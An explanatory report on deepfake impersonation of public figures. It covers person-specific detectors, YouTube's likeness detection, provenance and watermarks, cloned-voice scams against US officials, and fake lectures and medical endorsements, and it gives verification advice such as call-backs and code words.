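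When Boháček and Farid later published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they added vocal mannerisms to the facial and gestural ones.

### From eight hours to a few reference videos

Eight hours of footage is easy to find for a president but not for most scientists or civil servants. Newer detectors don't need that much footage of the speaker because, much like zero-shot cloning systems, they learn from many people how faces differ.

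*MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector, trained only on genuine interview videos of more than 5,000 people. A user can protect someone new by supplying genuine reference videos of that person, without retraining it. The detector fits a three-dimensional face model to each frame and describes the face with 150 numbers: 80 for face shape, 64 for expression and six for head position and angle. It summarises each three-second stretch and looks for the closest match in the reference videos. A separate part does the same for lip movement.

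In this comparison, a difference counts for more if it concerns something that hardly varies in the person's genuine videos. MOTIF also adjusts the score *S* to the person's normal range. It compares each reference video with the others, calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of those scores, and expresses the new score as

z = (S − μ)/σ

Suppose a speaker's genuine videos score 0.80 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05. A new clip that scores 0.65 gets (0.65 − 0.80)/0.05 = −3, which is far outside the usual range. For a speaker with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.15, the clip would get −1, which is within the usual range.

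Affatato and colleagues compared MOTIF with other detectors on four collections of fakes, before and after the kind of heavy compression that video platforms apply. The table gives average AUCs for five of the seven detectors.

| Detector | Type | Original quality | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | General | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| RealForensics | General | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| MOTIF | Person-specific | 0.91 | 0.86 |
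| ID-Reveal | Person-specific | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| POI-Forensics, video only | Person-specific | 0.76 | 0.75 |

On clean files, the best general detector beat MOTIF. Compression destroyed many of the traces that general detectors rely on, but it left the shape and movement of the face largely measurable. This helps with clips from social media, where the original file is rarely available, though an AUC of 0.86 still leaves many errors.

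Affatato and colleagues don't report how the results change with the amount of reference video, so it is unclear how many minutes a speaker needs. The detector in *Guard Me If You Know Me* (2025) works from a few genuine photographs of each person, so still pictures may require very little reference material. The researchers tested it on VIPBench, their collection of 80,080 manipulated or generated images of 22 people, which is unrelated to Tang and Groh's listening test.

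A useful detector for one person's voice has to measure something that clones copy less well than the speaker embedding. Voice logins already compare a clip's speaker embedding with those of the real person, and many of the Zhejiang clones passed. One candidate is the pronunciation of individual speech sounds, which a 2025 detector by Salvi, Negroni and colleagues analyses. Affatato and colleagues cite that detector as an example of the same reference-based approach. Accent and rhythm are also promising, since clones often get them wrong and speaker embeddings capture them poorly.

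### Whether newer generators copy the habits

In 2022, Boháček and Farid expected their combination of face and gestures to remain reliable for "at least a few years", because generators mostly produced faces and voices and rendered hands poorly. Generators have since begun to produce full-body gestures. Whether this defeats a detector depends on where a fake's gestures come from.

A habit-based detector ought to do well against an impostor who wears somebody else's face in a live call, because the gestures are the impostor's own. The typical movements of a face animated from one photograph should also differ from those of a speaker with strong habits. The hardest case is a system such as Avatar V, which HeyGen says can copy a person's habits from the same kind of footage that the detector uses. Neither Boháček and Farid nor Affatato and colleagues tested such a system.

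MOTIF seems to depend less on habits of movement than the Zelenskyy detector does, though the evidence is indirect. In an experiment without the separate lip analysis, the average AUC was 0.904 when the detector used only face shape, 0.897 with only expression and head movement, and 0.906 with both. Following the face over time instead of averaging each clip added at most 0.016. Affatato and colleagues suspect that their shape measurements also pick up some expression, so the two can't be separated cleanly.

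A detector that relies on the shape of the face is less effective when a fake reproduces that shape accurately. MOTIF's AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 on face swaps, where another person's head often remains underneath. It was 0.88 and 0.90 on two sets of videos that kept the target's appearance and took only the movement from someone else, and these fell to 0.77 and 0.83 after compression. Better likenesses will probably make such fakes more common and this approach less useful, unless it gets better at measuring movement.

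On lip-sync fakes, MOTIF had an AUC of 0.97 for one collection and 0.64 for another, although the same program had made both. An organisation should therefore test a person-specific detector before relying on it, using fakes made from its own speaker's videos, including old speeches with altered mouth movements.

### Likeness matching on YouTube

A person-specific detector is useful only once somebody has found the suspicious clip. Likeness matching searches for such clips. YouTube's system, called likeness detection, compares uploaded videos with the faces of people who have registered.

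Registration requires a government-issued ID and a short selfie video, and can take up to five days, according to YouTube's help page. YouTube makes a template, a numerical description of the face, from the selfie and videos on the person's own channel. The system then checks each new upload once. It doesn't check older videos, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Likeness detection*, so it won't find a fake uploaded before the person registered.

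YouTube named the first testers of its likeness detection in April 2025, including the entertainer MrBeast. In September it announced an expansion to everyone in its Partner Program, which shares income with video makers (Axios, *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*, 2025). The first of them got access in October.

YouTube began a pilot of likeness detection for government officials, political candidates and journalists on 10 March 2026, according to its *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that the company declined to say who was in the pilot, even when asked about President Trump. In April, YouTube opened likeness detection to entertainers and their agencies, whether or not they had a channel, according to its *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment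 industry* (2026).

In May, YouTube began opening the system to almost everyone aged 18 or over (Android Authority, *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself*, 2026). Researchers and advocates no longer have to be famous or earn money from videos to register, but YouTube still calls the feature experimental and doesn't offer it in every country. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, agreed in April to use it to protect its presenters.

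Other platforms may follow. TikTok was testing its own version in July (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*). For now, registering with YouTube does not protect against a fake that spreads only through a messaging app.

### What the matching finds and misses

The system is better at finding a face than at deciding whether a video is fake. YouTube warns that the matches may include genuine footage, such as other channels' short clips of a speaker's own videos. Sorting these out could take a lot of work for someone who is often in the news. YouTube also acknowledges that the system misses some fakes, which people can still report by hand, but it gives no error rates.

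A forger can also use someone's voice without showing their face. In April 2026 YouTube's likeness detection matched only faces, and reports differ on what has changed since. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes voice as an additional layer that makes matches more accurate. Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, writes that voice will come later. If voice only helps to confirm a face match, the system would miss a cloned voice played over unrelated pictures.

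On 4 December 2026 YouTube began to introduce a tool that searches for singing voices but not speech, so it does not help a scientist whose cloned voice narrates a false lecture. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, says that the tool is for participating artists and their representatives. Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, reports that they can have an imitation removed or leave it up.

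Finding a fake doesn't guarantee its removal, whatever legal rights the person may have. YouTube considers whether the video is realistic, whether it has value as parody, satire or a matter of public interest, and whether it shows a well-known person doing something such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate. According to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026), the company told reporters that very few videos had been removed by April 2026. Harmful fakes may be rare on YouTube, the system may miss them, or people may choose to leave most matches alone.

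Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a claim that blocks a video completely. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) lists the four grounds on which the uploader can dispute the claim: the person agreed; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; the video is neither altered nor AI-generated; or the person doesn't appear in it. Labelling the video as AI-generated is not a defence. A valid claim doesn't count as a strike against the channel.

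A tool meant to block fake videos can also block genuine ones. An official could file a claim against an authentic but embarrassing recording, and the uploader would have to dispute it while the news moved on. PPC Land notes that YouTube hasn't said how long reviews take or how many disputes succeed. An advocate who publishes footage of officials should therefore keep the original file.

### The privacy cost of registering a face

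YouTube stores the person's selfie video, full legal name and face template for up to three years after their last sign-in, and deletes them sooner if the person turns the feature off. Information from the ID stays in a separate payments profile, which the person has to delete themselves. Staff who review a removal request may see a picture from the selfie video, and other people who manage the channel can see the legal name beside a match.

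The system also has to scan the faces of people who never registered, including children, to find those who did. YouTube says it discards these scans immediately and can't use them to identify anyone.

In December 2025 CNBC reported experts' concern that Google, which owns YouTube, could later use the registered faces for other purposes. Google's privacy policy lets it train AI models on public content, including biometric information, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the report. YouTube replied that it uses the registration data only to verify identity and run the feature. It had no plans to change the policy but was considering clearer wording, according to Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI*. The help page now says that YouTube won't train generative models on this data without consent, and that it asks separately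 for permission to use the data to improve likeness matching.

For a minister or a well-known professor, the template adds little exposure, because anyone can already make one from public videos. The link between a face, a legal name and a government document is more sensitive. It matters most to an activist who publishes under a pseudonym or fears a government that might demand the records. Such a person may reasonably choose to search for fakes by hand.

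### Noise, signatures and watermarks on new recordings

Some defences change a recording before its owner publishes it. AntiFake, a research tool from 2023, adds slight noise to speech so that a cloning system produces a voice unlike the speaker's. Later tests have shown that this kind of protection is unreliable. Speakers also can't replace copies that others have saved, so the noise would have to work against cloning systems that don't exist yet. Treating a recording this way is therefore not a good reason to post more freely.

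Provenance records instead help to show that a recording is genuine. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a note of the file's origin and edits, then signs the note with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file and the note haven't changed since. The signature shows who vouches for the recording, but it doesn't prove that the events in it happened, because a dishonest organisation can sign a fake.

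A missing record is almost no evidence that a clip is fake, because most genuine clips have none, and uploading a file often removes its record. Suppose that 2% of genuine clips and no fakes still carry a valid record when they reach a viewer. If 1% of all clips are fake, then the share of fakes among clips without a record is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.98), or 1.02%, barely higher than among all clips.

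Watermarks, by contrast, help identify AI-generated clips. Google's SynthID marks the output of Google's own generators, and YouTube uses both SynthID and C2PA records to label AI-generated videos automatically. A watermark is good evidence that a clip came from a particular company's tool, but, as with AudioSeal in the Zhejiang tests, its absence doesn't show that a clip is genuine. A mark on a video can also mean that somebody used AI for a harmless effect. The European Union has required labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, but fraudsters are unlikely to add them.

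### With years of video already online

Protective noise does almost nothing for someone with a large archive, because a forger can use an older recording without it. Signing is also of limited use for old recordings, because a signature added today shows only that the organisation vouches for the file now, not that the file is unchanged since the speech. It is still worth the effort for new statements that others may want to forge or deny, provided the organisation keeps the signed file on its own website, where no platform can strip the signature.

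Registering with YouTube takes a public figure little effort and works only from the day it takes effect, so there is no reason to wait for a first fake. Someone in the office has to review the matches regularly, or the registration achieves nothing.

Person-specific detection is the only measure that benefits from an archive of the speaker's recordings, but it still needs a specialist to run it and interpret the result. The original recordings that an organisation keeps to settle disputes can also be used for detection if they cover several settings. Ideally, they also show the speaker's hands, which online copies may crop out. A forensic laboratory can then start its comparison the same day a serious fake appears.

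## Fake messages from senior US officials, 2023 to 2026

Likeness matching can't find a voicemail that an impostor leaves on someone's phone, and the person impersonated may not hear about it for weeks. Impostors have used such private messages to pose as some of the most prominent people in the US government.

### What the FBI described

On 15 May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many recipients were current or former senior federal or state officials, and others were their contacts. The impostors tried to build trust before seeking access to the recipient's personal accounts, for instance by sending a malicious link that supposedly led to another messaging app.

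In an update of 19 December, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI said the activity dated back to 2023. The impostors had posed as members of Congress and as senior White House, cabinet and state government officials. They had also contacted officials' relatives and acquaintances.

The impostor usually starts with a text message. They discuss a subject the recipient knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There they may bring up trade policy, a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. They may then ask the recipient to send a copy of a passport, transfer money abroad, introduce them to someone else, or share an authentication code that gives access to the recipient's contact list.

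The impostors use the contact list to send another round of messages, according to an FBI footnote quoted in CyberScoop's *FBI says ‘ongoing’ deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials*. They pose as the last victim, or as someone else the new target might expect to hear from.

A message that works on only 1% of recipients can still be worth sending. Suppose each stolen contact list has 400 names. If 1% of those people hand over their own contacts, each victim leads to four more, and those four lead to 16. The number of victims keeps growing as long as more than one person in 400, or 0.25%, gives in. The true threshold is higher because real contact lists overlap and people warn each other.

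It is unclear how many people received these messages. The FBI did not immediately answer that question in May 2025 (Vicens, 2025, *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*). The December update doesn't give the number of people or groups behind the messages, according to CyberScoop, so several unrelated groups may be using the same method.

In May 2025, senators, governors and business leaders received texts and calls from someone who impersonated Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, and seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone, according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*. Some recipients at first took the texts for official White House requests. Others said the messages didn't sound like her, and none came from her number.

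### Marco Rubio's voice on Signal

In mid-June 2025 someone opened a Signal account with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov, which looks official but is not the secretary of state's real address. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text invitation to talk on Signal. The department thought the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts.

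Hudson and Natanson report in *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign* that the messages imitated Rubio's writing style as well as his voice. Officials would not discuss the messages' contents, and the parts of the cable quoted in these reports don't identify the recordings used to make the voice. Rubio has given speeches and interviews for years, so the impostor had many recordings to choose from. Farid told Hudson and Natanson that 15 to 20 seconds of audio would be enough, which fits the results of the Zhejiang tests.

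The attempt apparently failed. An official quoted in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Hudson and Natanson could not establish whether anyone had replied. The recipients may have noticed something wrong with the voice, or thought it odd that the secretary of state would contact them from a new Signal account.

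### The call to Senator Cardin

The impostor who reached Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in September 2024 attempted something much harder, a Zoom call. The Kyiv Independent's *'Deepfake' caller posing as Ukraine's ex-foreign minister talks to US Senator* reports that Cardin's office received the request on 19 September in an email supposedly from Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently left office as Ukraine's foreign minister.

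Cardin knew Kuleba from past meetings, as Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator* (2024) notes. Even so, the caller's face and voice matched what he expected, according to Senate aides quoted by Stars and Stripes (2024). Cardin became suspicious because the caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, adding "I need to know your answer", and seemed to want him to comment on a candidate in the coming US election. Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation* takes these details from a notice by the Senate's security office, which also noted the attempt's "technical sophistication and believability".

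Cardin ended the call and his office alerted the authorities. He later said that the deception was immediately clear, but the aides' account suggests that the copy was convincing until the conversation turned to politics. In this case, neither the face nor the voice made an acquaintance suspicious, though one senator's experience can't settle whether people who know a speaker can detect a good copy.

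People briefed on the investigation suspected that the Russian government wanted a quote to use in propaganda. Kuleba blamed "Russian pranksters". The reports don't say what footage of him the impostor used, if any.

### A voicemail in Osceola County

Local officials have far less footage online than foreign ministers, but impostors may now copy them too. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, reported in October that a resident of Osceola County, Florida, had received a voicemail in Steve Moser's voice and a picture of him. Sheriff Chris Blackmon said scammers had cloned Moser's voice. The local news report that Cole cites covers fake calls about arrest warrants.

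Cole calls Moser the county's sheriff, but the Florida Sheriffs Association's *Sheriff Chris Blackmon* page lists Blackmon as sheriff. The report Cole cites describes the voice as a captain's, and *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) describes it as a deputy's. Cole doesn't report where the scammers found a recording or whether the resident paid.

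The story used in these calls works without a cloned voice. *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say* (Herbet, 2026) describes its revival in July, when callers posed as police or deputies and demanded payment over arrest warrants or jury duty. Cole also mentions recent cases in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Reports of those cases don't explicitly mention cloning, although they note that some callers sounded similar to local officers. The right accent and an official tone may be enough to convince someone who has never met the officer.

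### How strong the evidence of AI is

Officials and journalists describe all these cases as AI impersonation, but the public evidence for that is thin.

| Voice | Basis for saying that AI was used |
|---|---|
| Officials in the FBI's warnings | The FBI states it as fact; its notices include no recordings or technical analysis |
| Susie Wiles | Some recipients heard a voice like hers; press reports call AI a possibility |
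| Marco Rubio | The State Department cable states it; press reports quote no analysis |
| Dmytro Kuleba | People briefed on the investigation thought it likely |
| Steve Moser | The county sheriff states it |

Reports differ on what the State Department established in the Cardin case. GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle* reports that department officials told the senator the caller was a deepfake. NBC News' *Sen. Ben Cardin says he was targeted by apparent deepfake call* (2024) reports only that the department confirmed the caller wasn't Kuleba, which would also be true if the caller were a human mimic.

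Earlier cases are a reason for caution about calling an impersonation a deepfake. In June 2022 the mayors of several European capitals held video calls with someone who appeared to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Franziska Giffey, then mayor of Berlin, quickly called it a deepfake, according to Fortune (2022). But the journalist Daniel Laufer found that the pictures came from a real interview with Klitschko on YouTube. He argued that a deepfake would have altered the frames so they no longer matched the interview. The impostors may therefore have re-edited genuine footage, according to Digital Watch's *European mayors fooled into calls with fake Kyiv mayor*. A year earlier, a prankster had impersonated the Russian opposition politician Leonid Volkov using makeup, camera angles and a natural resemblance, according to the Washington Examiner's *European mayors fooled by deepfake of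 Kyiv Mayor Vitali Klitschko*.

AI is a more plausible explanation in 2025 and 2026 than it was in 2022, because cloning a voice from public recordings has become easy. We can't tell from these cases how little audio an impostor needs, because none of the reports identifies the source recording. Whether the voice is a clone or an actor hardly matters to the person who answers the phone, since a check that catches a clone will also catch an actor.

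### What the voice contributed

In each case the voice supported a story that was already persuasive for other reasons. The supposed senders held high office, and a foreign minister has reason to take a message from Rubio seriously. Few people feel free to question a sheriff's officer who mentions an arrest warrant, and the warrant also creates urgency. The messages described in the FBI's notices rely more on flattery, since an invitation to meet the president or join a board gives the target a reason to keep talking.

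Switching apps helps the impostor because it explains why the message comes from an unfamiliar number or account, and it moves the conversation away from the channels where the target has dealt with the real person. The request was also believable because members of the Trump administration regularly used Signal for government business.

Some impostors don't use a real person's voice or name. CBS News describes a separate campaign from April 2025, which industry partners attributed to an actor associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The sender posed as a nonexistent State Department official and invited people to a meeting to try to gain lasting access to their Gmail accounts. The targets included think-tank scholars, journalists, and activists and dissidents based in Eastern Europe. Researchers and advocates therefore have to expect to receive such messages, as well as to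 have their own voices faked.

A cloned voice is also easier to pass off in a voicemail than in a conversation. As Farid points out, a voicemail isn't interactive. The recipient can't ask about last month's meeting or keep the speaker talking, and a few seconds of speech give little chance to notice an unusual rhythm or a wrong word. Cardin's caller had to imitate Kuleba's face, voice and way of thinking all at once, and failed at the last. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, likewise ended his call with the fake Klitschko after what he called strange and provocative questions.

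An impostor eventually has to ask for what they want, and an unusual request gives the target a chance to notice the deception. A request that fits the supposed sender's job, such as an introduction to a colleague, is much less likely to raise suspicion.

### Looking for flaws

In both notices, the FBI tells people to look for distorted hands and feet, unrealistic faces, wrong shadows, unnatural movements and a lag in voice calls. It also warns that AI-generated content is now often hard to identify.

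The second point is the better guide. Most of the listed flaws can't occur in texts or voicemails, which are the messages the notices cover. Because people are poor at spotting good fakes, the absence of an obvious flaw is very weak evidence that a message is real. A lag is weak evidence either way, since bad connections cause it too.

The notices also advise listening closely to tone and word choice, but note that a clone can sound nearly identical to the real person. Word choice is more useful than tone. Some recipients of the fake Wiles messages noticed that the messages didn't sound like her, and Cardin noticed questions that Kuleba was unlikely to ask. But spotting such differences requires knowing the person, and the Rubio impostor imitated his writing style.

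### Calling back

The FBI's main recommendation is to find a number for the supposed sender independently and call it, which works however good the clone is.

It isn't safe to verify a caller using a number given in the message or shown on the phone's display. In 2025 the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida warned of callers who demanded money over missed jury duty, and some of those calls appeared to come from the office's real main line. In 2026 scammers posing as one of the office's senior officers left voicemails with a number unconnected to the office, so anyone who called it would have reached the scammers.

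Checking by reply in the same app is not safe, because an impostor who has taken over a colleague's account will read the question and answer it. The FBI advises confirming new contact details through a previously confirmed platform or a trusted source. The same care applies when reporting a fraud, since a 2026 FBI notice describes scammers who pose as bureau staff and target earlier victims again.

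Such a check worked in the Cardin case, but only after the call, when his office contacted the State Department. His staff could have contacted Ukraine's embassy as soon as the email arrived. It is hard to estimate from news reports how many frauds call-backs prevent, because a successful check leaves no victim and seldom makes the news.

The staff time needed for call-backs depends mostly on which calls an office checks. If an office takes 200 calls a day and each call-back takes five minutes, checking every caller would take nearly 17 hours. If only ten callers ask for money, documents, contact details or a private conversation with the director, checking those ten would take 50 minutes. So an office should decide whether to call back based on what the caller wants rather than how important or familiar they sound.

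A junior employee may also hesitate to tell a minister that they will call back, and a genuine minister may resent it. The director can make this easier by announcing the callback rule in advance and accepting it without complaint when it delays the director's own calls. Some people can't expect to reach a minister personally, so the ministry's switchboard or an embassy has to be able to confirm quickly whether a message is genuine.

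### Code words and a second person

The FBI recommends that families agree on a secret word or phrase. It is free and takes seconds to use, so it suits a frightening call about a relative.

The person who receives the call should ask for the word and never say it or hint at it. The group should agree on the word in person, because an impostor who takes over an account may find it in old messages. If someone says the word to a caller who may be an impostor, the group needs a new one.

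Code words suit a family or a small team much better than a busy office. A press officer can't share a secret with every journalist who might call, and a word that 200 people know won't stay secret for long. A director could agree on a code word with the few colleagues who might get urgent instructions from her, and use call-backs for everyone else.

Requiring a second person's approval helps protect payments and documents, but it adds little if that person relies on the first one's impression of the voice or joins the same call, instead of confirming the request separately, preferably with the person who supposedly made it. Cole mentions a fraud from February 2026 in which scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million. Her account is brief and doesn't cover the bank's checks, so readers can't tell from it whether a second approval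 was missing or failed.

This measure delays genuine payments and occupies two people, so many organisations would reserve it for larger amounts, new recipients or changed bank details. It doesn't protect information disclosed in conversation. If Cardin had answered the question about missiles, nobody could have withdrawn the answer. It is also too slow for an authentication code, which someone can read out in seconds. The FBI's rule is never to provide such a code by email, text or encrypted message.

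People whose voices are easy to copy can set similar rules for their own contacts. The Pinellas sheriff's office tells residents that it will never call, text or email to ask for money. A scientist or an official could tell colleagues that they never request payments, codes or documents by voice message. Colleagues could then suspect any message that makes such a request, without having to judge whether the voice is real. The rule takes almost no time to follow, but it stops working the first time the real person breaks it.

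## Fake lectures and endorsements by real scientists and doctors

Viewers of a fake lecture on YouTube can't phone the professor to check it, as they could with the supposed sender of a suspicious voicemail. The forger also doesn't need any particular viewer to believe it. If 100,000 people see an advertisement in which a doctor recommends a pill and one in 500 buys it, the seller has 200 customers. A channel that runs ads can earn money even from viewers who have doubts.

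*Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), a September paper in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, classifies the ways people use fake doctors. According to *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026), these include product endorsements, disinformation, phishing (tricking people into giving up private data) and engagement farming (posting whatever attracts views). Several of these uses also apply to fakes of other experts.

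### An astronomer on God and aliens

In early September 2026, a YouTube channel called "Dr. Jiří Grygar vysvětluje" ("Dr Jiří Grygar explains") began posting lectures on God, extraterrestrials and life after death. Grygar is a 90-year-old Czech astronomer known for explaining science to the public. On 24 September, iROZHLAS (2026), Czech Radio's news site, warned that he had nothing to do with the videos. In about five weeks, the channel drew some 147,000 views on ten videos and gained over a thousand subscribers, according to Slížek in *Falešný Jiří Grygar kázal na YouTube o Bohu a mimozemšťanech*.

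Grygar's son Lukáš, a journalist, learned of the channel when someone sent him a link. The channel's description claimed that his father had personally given permission. Lukáš thought this was nonsense but checked, in case the operator meant well. He then commented under several videos that the family wanted the channel closed, but nobody replied. Some commenters said the lectures were fake, while others believed they were genuine.

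The videos copied the voice and delivery very faithfully, but the face was better in some than in others. The face also looked 15 to 20 years too young. The forger may have used old recordings, though software that smooths skin could have the same effect.

Lukáš Grygar found that YouTube's reporting form let him report an imitation of another channel, but not an AI imitation of a person. He chose "legal issue", added links to genuine videos for comparison and got an automatic confirmation. Since 2024, YouTube has accepted privacy complaints about AI imitations of people through a separate process. Grygar also filed a criminal complaint and asked his Facebook followers to report the channel. The channel seems to have stayed online into October, five weeks from the start of September and at least a week after Czech Radio's warning.

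Slížek says such fakes are made to earn advertising revenue. YouTube normally shares this revenue only with channels that have 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. With 147,000 views, the Grygar channel would have reached 4,000 hours if the average view lasted 98 seconds. It may have barely qualified, but that doesn't show that YouTube paid the operator.

### Doctors who recommend pills

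In August 2026 UZ Gent, a Belgian university hospital, warned of fake videos in which its doctors, including Professor Piet Hoebeke, seemed to endorse products unconnected with the hospital. CaraComp's *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports similar warnings earlier that year from the university hospital UZ Leuven and, in April, from the Belgian doctors' association BVAS. UZ Leuven's notice *Fake advertising on social media* (2025) describes advertisements that misused the hospital's name and logo but doesn't mention AI, so this kind of fraud can apparently start without a copied face.

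CaraComp also cites the security company Check Point, which tracked over 200 fraudulent pharmaceutical advertisements from October 2025. About 72% used fake video, a cloned voice or a stolen professional identity. That figure doesn't show how common deepfakes are, because it includes stolen identities, which can require only a name and a photograph.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found hundreds of videos of AI-generated doctors promoting supplements, according to *Deepfake ‘doctors’* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS. Some were fakes of David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who specialises in children's health. In one he seemed to be discussing the menopause, and in another he appeared to swear and make misogynistic remarks. TikTok at first judged some of the videos acceptable and took six weeks after his complaint to remove them, according to eWeek's *AI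 Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation*. Full Fact also found eight fakes of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England.

华侨网's *人工智慧深度偽造 魁省名醫兜售產品* (2026) reports that fake videos of François Marquis, who runs the intensive care unit at Maisonneuve-Rosemont Hospital in Montreal, promote supplements and supposed cancer treatments. Marquis told reporters that a man who believed he was the seller had come into the unit to demand a refund for medicine that never arrived. Marquis was glad that the man had received nothing, and worries most about patients who stop taking their real medicine. He reported the videos to Quebec's medical college and the police, but says he can do little except denounce them publicly.

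The profits go to sellers whom neither the doctor nor the buyer can easily identify. The doctor has to deal with the complaints.

### A political scientist on at least 58 channels

Many lectures and interviews by John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, have been filmed. His office found 43 YouTube channels with fakes of him in English and Chinese, according to *Whack-a-mole* (2026), an AFP news agency report carried by eNCA. In one clip with a Mandarin voiceover, he seemed to say that American influence in Asia was weakening as China's grew.

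*A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes 15 more channels that showed deepfakes of Mearsheimer giving political analysis in Spanish, which he barely speaks. He hadn't known about the channels, which opened between October 2025 and January 2026 and together had more than 170,000 subscribers.

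YouTube let Mearsheimer's office report a whole channel only if his name or picture appeared in its title, description or avatar. An employee therefore had to file a separate request for every video. After months of this, YouTube closed 41 of the 43 channels, but new ones kept appearing, some under misspelled names such as "Jhon Mearsheimer".

Making the fakes takes far less time than removing them. If finding a video and filling in the removal form takes 20 minutes, requesting the removal of 300 videos takes 100 hours. Reporters from Maldita.es took a few minutes to make a Spanish video of Mearsheimer with HeyGen, the service the network used. They didn't have to upload any footage, because HeyGen's gallery of ready-made presenters included his likeness under the name David.

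The Spanish network wasn't earning money from YouTube advertising as of 11 February 2026. By then, some of its channels had replaced fakes of Mearsheimer with clips of village life in Pakistan, where the operators seem to be based, while keeping the old links and view counts. Rafael González, an expert at the Spanish AI observatory OdiseIA, thinks the operators used Mearsheimer to gain an audience quickly and build up channels they could reuse. If he is right, the 170,000 subscribers were valuable to them even without advertising income.

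Maldita.es found the voices in these videos robotic and the movements unnatural. But in *John Mearsheimer on His Fake AI Problem* (2026), Mearsheimer writes that some fakes of him deceive people who know him well, though he may have had better videos in mind. The American astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has said that friends, including the actor Terry Crews, believed fake science clips of him, according to the Daily Dot. CaraComp mentions a doctor's brother-in-law who acted on a fake and recommended the product to friends, some of whom bought it.

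The listening tests didn't settle whether acquaintances can reject a good copy. These stories show that people who aren't expecting a fake can be fooled by a copy of someone they know. They can't show how often acquaintances recognize a fake, because those who do have less reason to contact the person about it.

### AI researchers, climate scientists and campaigners

There are few well-documented fakes of AI researchers, climate scientists or campaigners. One is a doctored BBC interview from 2023 in which the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg seemed to call for "vegan grenades". A German satirist made it, and others then shared it as genuine.

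The closest parallels come from other fields. One YouTube channel used fakes of the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb to make claims about the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS that contradicted his essays. PrimeTimer reported that YouTube removed the channel after Loeb contacted the company's representatives. Two economists, the American Jeffrey Sachs and the former Greek minister Yanis Varoufakis, have also complained of repeated fakes.

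Fakes of AI researchers may be more common than the few documented cases suggest. Fact-checkers concentrate on health and elections, and reporters may never notice a fake with a few hundred views. Sachs told AFP that even his office often doesn't notice fakes until they have been online for a while.

### What the archive adds and what fame adds

Recorded lectures are technically well suited to forgery because the camera stays still, the light is even and one person speaks for an hour. A forger doesn't have to separate voices or search for a clear view of the face. But the documented fakes seem to have used very little of this material. In most of the Spanish videos Mearsheimer wears the same clothes in front of the same background, which matches some of his own videos. The fakes of Taylor-Robinson and Selbie both used footage from the same 2017 event.

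A long archive is probably more useful for writing the script than for cloning the voice or face. González points out that analysts like Mearsheimer express themselves in a recognisable, structured way, which a language model can imitate. Varoufakis says his deepfake doubles mix things he might have said with things he never would. That mixture is harder to dismiss than a fake lecture about aliens.

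Famous people are more useful to forgers because viewers click on a face they recognise and believe a doctor they have seen on television for years. John Cormack, a British doctor quoted by NDTV in 2024, said that media doctors had spent a great deal of time building an image of trustworthiness. A forger who copies one of them benefits from that image. In September 2026 a fake news interview had the German television doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen promise a cure for diabetes within 17 hours, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Medfakes*.

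Yet a seller may not need a famous person, or even a real one. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) found 232 Facebook accounts that posted health advice and had 81.5 million followers in total, counting people once for each account they follow. About 84 of the accounts used AI-generated characters posing as doctors. Many people will evidently follow someone who wears a white coat and speaks confidently. Taylor-Robinson wasn't a celebrity either, and whoever faked him talking about the menopause didn't care what his real specialty was.

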